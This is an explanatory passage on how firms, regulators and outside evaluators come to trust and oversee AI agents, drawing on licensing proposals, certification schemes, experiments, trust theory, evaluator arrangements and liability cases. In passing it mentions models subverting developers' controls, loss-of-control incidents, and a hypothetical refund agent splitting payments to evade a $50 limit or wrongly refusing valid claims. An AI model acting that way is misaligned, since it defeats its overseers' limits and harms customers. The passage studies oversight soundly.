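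Patil and colleagues also identify a serious limit to comparing AI systems with trainees. Trust in a trainee grows because the trainee learns from supervision and is morally accountable for the outcome. An AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction, isn't accountable, and may get worse when its developer updates it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes oversight that protects the quality of care from supervision that also develops a doctor's skills.

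This means that the clerks' corrections may not have a lasting effect. A new colleague who spends an afternoon learning about gift returns from a clerk will probably handle them better the next week, but the agent may repeat its mistakes on Monday even after a clerk corrects 20 of its gift refunds. The shop can add the corrections to the agent's instructions, but someone has to do that and then test the changed agent.

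### Licences for clinical AI

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model can do many tasks, and one company may build it and another adapt it. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) therefore ask whether such systems should be licensed, as doctors and nurse practitioners are.

*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out a proposal for licensing AI systems. A system would first pass exams in defined skills, then work under supervision at accredited health centres, as doctors do in residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. The system would retake updated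 tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke the licence.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific licensing proposal in April 2026, which Bergman explains in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. An AI system would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and pass any relevant specialist examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients in a particular clinic while clinicians reviewed the cases. A licence would last one or two years and cover defined work in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing independently. Congress would create a federal office to run the scheme, and developers' fees would fund it.

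Bergman's main argument is that a system that handles routine cases alone could give patients access to care at a rural clinic that has lost its physicians, while helping existing doctors work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of them. The argument is strong where the alternative is no care, but the quality of the licence also matters more there, because patients have nobody else to notice a mistake.

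The examination is the weakest part of the scheme. It works for people partly because candidates have spent years in medical school and with patients, and a model can reach the median score without that experience. Supervised work in the clinic is much better evidence. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital's patients. Annual retesting seems too infrequent for a model that changes every month, unless the licence also requires tests after each change.

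In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published with the proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call it "a clever thought experiment". Campaigners have since drafted similar legislation. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would create a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, with technologists and clinicians as members, and distinguish informational from autonomous roles. ALEC, a group that drafts model laws for American state legislators, defines four kinds of service in its *Clinical AI Services Act*: informational, advisory, supervised autonomous and autonomous. State legislators can copy these model bills, which have no legal force of their own. Utah's pilot relies on a temporary waiver of the rules and does not license the system as a practitioner.

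The Cicero Institute's bill also states that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. The concern is reasonable, because professions have sometimes used licensing to keep competitors out. But a developer could use the clause to challenge a board that wants another 1,000 supervised cases.

### Autonomy certificates and commercial certification

A certificate could also cover how an agent involves its user, whatever kind of work the agent does. Feng and colleagues propose a scheme in which a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is like a safety case, but in it the developer argues that the agent will operate at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body runs private tests and either issues a certificate or asks for a better agent or a better case. Other developers and other agents could then read the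 certificate before working with the agent.

Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. If the developer adds a tool that can edit a database, the certificate may no longer hold and the developer would have to apply again, although minor changes could get a faster review. This system is stricter than an annual licence and suits software better, but it could be slow. If the developer changes the refund agent every four weeks and each full review takes six weeks, the version in use will never have a current certificate.

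Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, non-profit organisations or companies could issue certificates. Their scheme is a proposal, but some commercial certification already exists. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a standard for the agents themselves.

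A company that wants a commercial certificate normally pays for the audit. An auditor that fails too many clients may therefore lose business to a more lenient one. A government office that charges developers fees doesn't face this risk, because they can't choose a different office. Insurance could reduce the auditor's conflict of interest if the insurer has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss, because a careless audit would then cost the insurer money. The shop should ask both who performed the audit and who bears that loss.

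Even an honest certificate leaves much unproven. A management certificate shows that the vendor has procedures, but the vendor could follow them and still build an agent that misreads refund policies. An autonomy certificate at level 4 would show that the refund agent stops for approval when it should, but not that it calculates refunds correctly or that the clerk reads them before approving. Feng and colleagues argue that a level 4 agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none.

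### Experiments on calling AI an employee

Some firms have gone beyond comparing AI agents with employees and given the agents names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm BCG, leaders hope this will make the technology feel less foreign to workers, or signal ambition to investors and customers.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling an AI system an employee changes how managers check its work. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their firm lists AI agents on its org charts. The final experiment, dated to January 2026 in the AEA RCT Registry entry *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, included 813 of these managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The documents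 were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly told each manager that they came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant average effect on the main outcomes. It did affect managers whose firms list AI agents on their charts. The last column of the table is the average for the "tool" label plus the estimated effect of the "employee" label.

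| Managers in firms with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Accuracy score, which also counts false alarms | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

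If the detection rate fell from 37% to 30%, the amount at which the refund shop's $2 check pays for itself would rise from about $270 to $333. The human label did not produce a similar fall in accuracy, so the managers weren't simply relaxing because somebody else had written the draft. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles told HRD, a magazine for personnel managers, that the managers were "kicking it down the road". MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a firm with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made it.

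The extra requests for review were partly justified. The researchers rewarded managers for requesting a second review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had found most. In firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often when the AI was labelled an "employee". These managers checked less well, but they were also more likely to get a second review when they needed one. In a real firm, the second reviewer's time costs money, and that person may assume that the first has already read the document carefully.

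The researchers registered the study in advance, but the paper is still a preliminary draft. If the affected managers made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, only about 60 saw each label. The evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker than the evidence for the change in requests for review. Firms also chose whether to put agents on their charts, so another difference between the firms could explain why the label mattered only in some. The researchers checked firm size, industry and managers' use of AI, and none of these explained the pattern.

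BCG's summary of an article by three of the same researchers and a colleague, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18% fewer errors. The summary omits that the effect appeared only in the smaller group, so a reader could easily conclude that the label weakens everyone's checking.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people blame a human more when the human's teammate is an AI system. In four studies, about 1,800 participants in total read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no indication of who had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person,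 even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers explain this by suggesting that people see AI as having less freedom to choose its actions.

Both findings can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues found their shift in blame by comparing two labels for the same AI system. Wiles and colleagues also measured how well people checked real documents, whereas participants in the bank studies only judged imagined events, and those studies were not preregistered. A shop that names its agent should still name the manager who answers for it, so that responsibility doesn't depend on how people feel about the label.

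### Where the comparison breaks

Kate Jones's image of hiring thousands of people understates one risk. Copies of an agent share the same faults, so taking on a thousand of them is a single hiring decision, and the shop should vet an agent much more carefully than it vets a clerk. Copying also makes references more useful, because another shop can describe exactly the same version of the agent, although the vendor will probably choose which shops to recommend.

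An employer can also assume that the clerk who passed probation is the same person who comes to work afterwards, whereas a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name or position in the organisation chart. Defenders of licensing can answer that some human licences already involve repeated testing. Airline pilots, for example, have regular simulator checks and need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft. This approach suits an agent better than a clerk's permanent contract does, provided that each new version of the model is treated as a new type.

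Punishment is harder to carry over from employees to AI systems. A clerk who may lose a bonus or a job has a reason to be careful. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that the firm wouldn't give an AI system a poor review or withhold its bonus, and that the fault was "on the technology". An organisation can withdraw an agent to prevent further errors, but the threat of withdrawal gives the agent no incentive to be careful.

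The licensing proposals deal with this by penalising people and companies. A developer whose system loses its licence loses sales. In the scheme Penn LDI describes, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for systems with restricted licences or higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as autonomy increases. Developers would then have a reason not to ask for more autonomy than their systems can handle. The rule is harder on the clinician, who could be liable for hundreds of decisions a day but have time to read only a few.

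Defenders can also fairly say that the comparison need not be exact. Kate Jones uses it to argue that supervision must come before access, which is sound advice whether or not an agent resembles a person. Managers can plan an agent's deployment as carefully as a new job, with written duties, limits and a trial period. The clerk's screen can still label each draft as a tool's output, which the clerk is responsible for checking.

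## Who has to trust whom

A clerk who checks the agent's drafts still has to take a lot on trust. The clerk relies on limits set by the managers, who relied on the developer's test reports when setting them. The customer relies on all of these people, usually without having agreed to.

### What evidence passes along the chain

| Who relies on whom | Evidence that arrives | Evidence that drops out |
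|---|---|---|
| The shop on the developer | Test scores, known faults, terms of use | The test cases, near misses, and whatever the developer treats as a trade secret |
| The clerk on the shop | The operating envelope and the case on the screen | Error rates for each kind of request, the reasons for the limits, last night's model update |
| The customer on both firms | A decision, and perhaps a notice that an AI system was involved | Almost everything else |

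Even with a complete report from the developer, the shop wouldn't know everything it needs to about the agent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, explains that people can seldom learn much from test results about settings the testers didn't try. The shop can learn some of what's missing by testing the agent on its own cases, but it can't recover what the developer withheld.

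The clerk needs less information than the managers but often gets too little. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that employees should be able to learn what an agent did, what authorised it to act, and how to challenge or reverse the result. It also reports that 70% of employees are comfortable with AI acting by itself if they can step in when needed. But the research on inattentive reviewers suggests that many of them would not step in when they should.

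The customer is in the weakest position. Someone who bought a lamp did not volunteer for a staged deployment, and can't see the agent's error rate or compare it with another shop's. (In Utah, even the medical licensing board learned of the prescription pilot only after it began.) Yet the customer is the only one in the chain who knows whether the lamp arrived broken. If the shop offers no way to contest a refusal, its managers never get that evidence and the developer never hears about the fault.

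### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much over-rely on it, and people who trust it too little leave a useful system idle. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. For example, a clerk with 20 seconds for each case may approve refunds that an agent proposes without trusting the agent at all.

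Suppose, as before, that the refund agent gets 0.5% of ordinary refunds and 5% of gift refunds wrong, and that a $2 check catches 70% of errors. On average, a check then saves more than it costs for ordinary refunds above $571 and gift refunds above $57. After Christmas, the shop handles 120 gift refunds a day, averaging $100, and 480 ordinary ones of $20. A manager who admires the agent's work on lost parcels might over-rely on it and let all the gift refunds through unchecked. The shop would then lose about $600 a day to errors. Checking the gift refunds would cost $240 a day and prevent $420 of that loss.

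The manager then discovers the losses and orders a check on every refund. Checking the 480 ordinary refunds costs $960 a day and saves about $34, so the manager is now under-relying on the same agent.

Trust can also match an agent's average reliability but be wrong for every individual case. The agent's overall error rate is 1.4%, and a manager who relied on that figure would check nothing below $204, so the $100 gift refunds would still go out unread. Lee and See use "resolution" for the ability to tell cases where an agent is reliable from cases where it is less so. Experienced Claude Code users, who often let the agent act without approvals, need this ability too, since an agent that edits files reliably may still make mistakes with a live database.

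### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that person. On this definition, having a clerk approve every refund reduces the need to trust the agent, and promoting the agent increases it. They name three grounds for trust: ability, which is skill in a particular field; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive; and integrity, which is keeping to principles that this person accepts.

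A track record is good evidence of ability for the kinds of case it covers, within the limits set by the rule of three, but it is much weaker evidence of integrity. An agent that has paid 3,000 refunds of $20 has never had a reason to split a payment to get under the $50 limit, so the scope tests described earlier are better evidence of what it would do with an $80 refund.

Benevolence is the hardest of the three to judge from results, and it isn't clear that the word applies to a refund agent, though it does apply to the firms. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims and never pays a false one. The shop's accounts would look good, because a wrong refusal saves the shop money and costs only the customer. A record of the shop's losses therefore can't show whether customers should trust the agent. The managers would have to count wrong refusals separately and assign them a cost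 even when nobody complains.

### Trust or reliance

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system. Many follow Annette Baier, who argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be annoyed when it fails, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed.

Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Some theories hold that trust requires the trusted party to have feelings such as goodwill, and others that it requires a party that can be held responsible. Ryan argues that AI systems meet neither condition. They do satisfy theories that define trust as a rational prediction of good performance, but Ryan considers such a prediction to be reliance rather than trust. He also thinks that calling an AI system trustworthy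 does harm because it diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it.

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that to trust something is to rely on it while no longer asking whether it is reliable. Climbers trust their ropes in this way, and people trust their online calendars. This kind of trust is unavoidable because nobody has time to question everything they depend on, but it leaves people very exposed when something they trust fails.

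Nguyen better describes a clerk who, by the fiftieth approval of the day, has stopped asking whether the agent is right. Ryan better explains blame, since only people and firms can apologise to the customer and compensate them. The two views are compatible on responsibility. If the clerk has stopped questioning the agent, someone should have decided beforehand that this was safe for that kind of refund, and that person answers for the decision. If the approval screen encouraged the clerk to stop, its designer shares the blame.

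### Trust as a developer's ground for autonomy

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its models to have. Anthropic promises to try to give Claude more autonomy as trust in its values and behaviour increases, and expects to widen the range of actions that AI systems in general may take by themselves. It sees giving them high-stakes power that nobody can take back as a much larger step, and wants to avoid that for now. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because training is imperfect and people can't yet verify a model's values well.

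This applies staged deployment to a model's character as well as its work. The order is sensible, but the constitution doesn't specify how to measure trust or how much is needed for the next step, so outsiders have little to check. The approach also depends partly on integrity and benevolence, and a track record is weakest as evidence of those qualities.

One objection is that the developer is judging its own product. Anthropic earns more when customers give Claude more work, and it holds most of the evidence on whether they should. The same is true of OpenAI and its models.

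### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The developers' main response has been to offer outsiders access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every company building the most advanced models give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to use an independent auditor or evaluator.

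Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms are taken from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo's are from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat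 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must be brought in before substantive talks with others |
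| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
| Right to explain publicly how redactions limit the findings | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Goodfire's role is even less like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

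METR's earlier reviews are the best evidence that an outsider with access will disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

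Readers still can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study of research speed described earlier, is heavily redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying the details would help others go faster. He also described the study as separate from the September commitment, so the study doesn't yet show how well the new arrangement works.

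Ensuring that evaluators are independent is also difficult. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, but the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too big to need the fee, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's success. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter.

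Staff may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Evaluators are also short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though it considered their judgement significantly worse than a person's.

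Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit. The evaluators also look for different faults from the ones that worry a shop. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Even if it finds that they don't, the shop's managers won't learn from that how often the refund agent misreads the policy on gifts.

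### Who pays for an error

For a customer, the law can partly make up for missing evidence, because a firm that has to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned almost exactly the refund agent's job. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

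Air Canada denied that it was liable for the information its chatbot gave. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one page of the site against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would be easy to apply to the shop.

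No employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer. If a clerk had approved it, the airline would probably still have had to pay, since employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Supervision matters more to liability when the supervisor and the developer are separate parties. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury in 2025 considered a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The driver was required to watch the road but had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share came to about $243 million including punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. The verdict suggests that a developer can't always escape liability by requiring a person to supervise.

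The contract between the shop and its vendor usually decides who bears a loss, so the managers should check it for a cap on the vendor's liability before they raise the agent's limits. Public authorities may also sue developers directly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at the company. The allegations remain unproven.

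The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer whom the agent wrongly refused $50 would have to use contract or consumer law. Moffatt's claim took 15 months from the chatbot's answer to the tribunal's decision, and few people would pursue $50 for that long.
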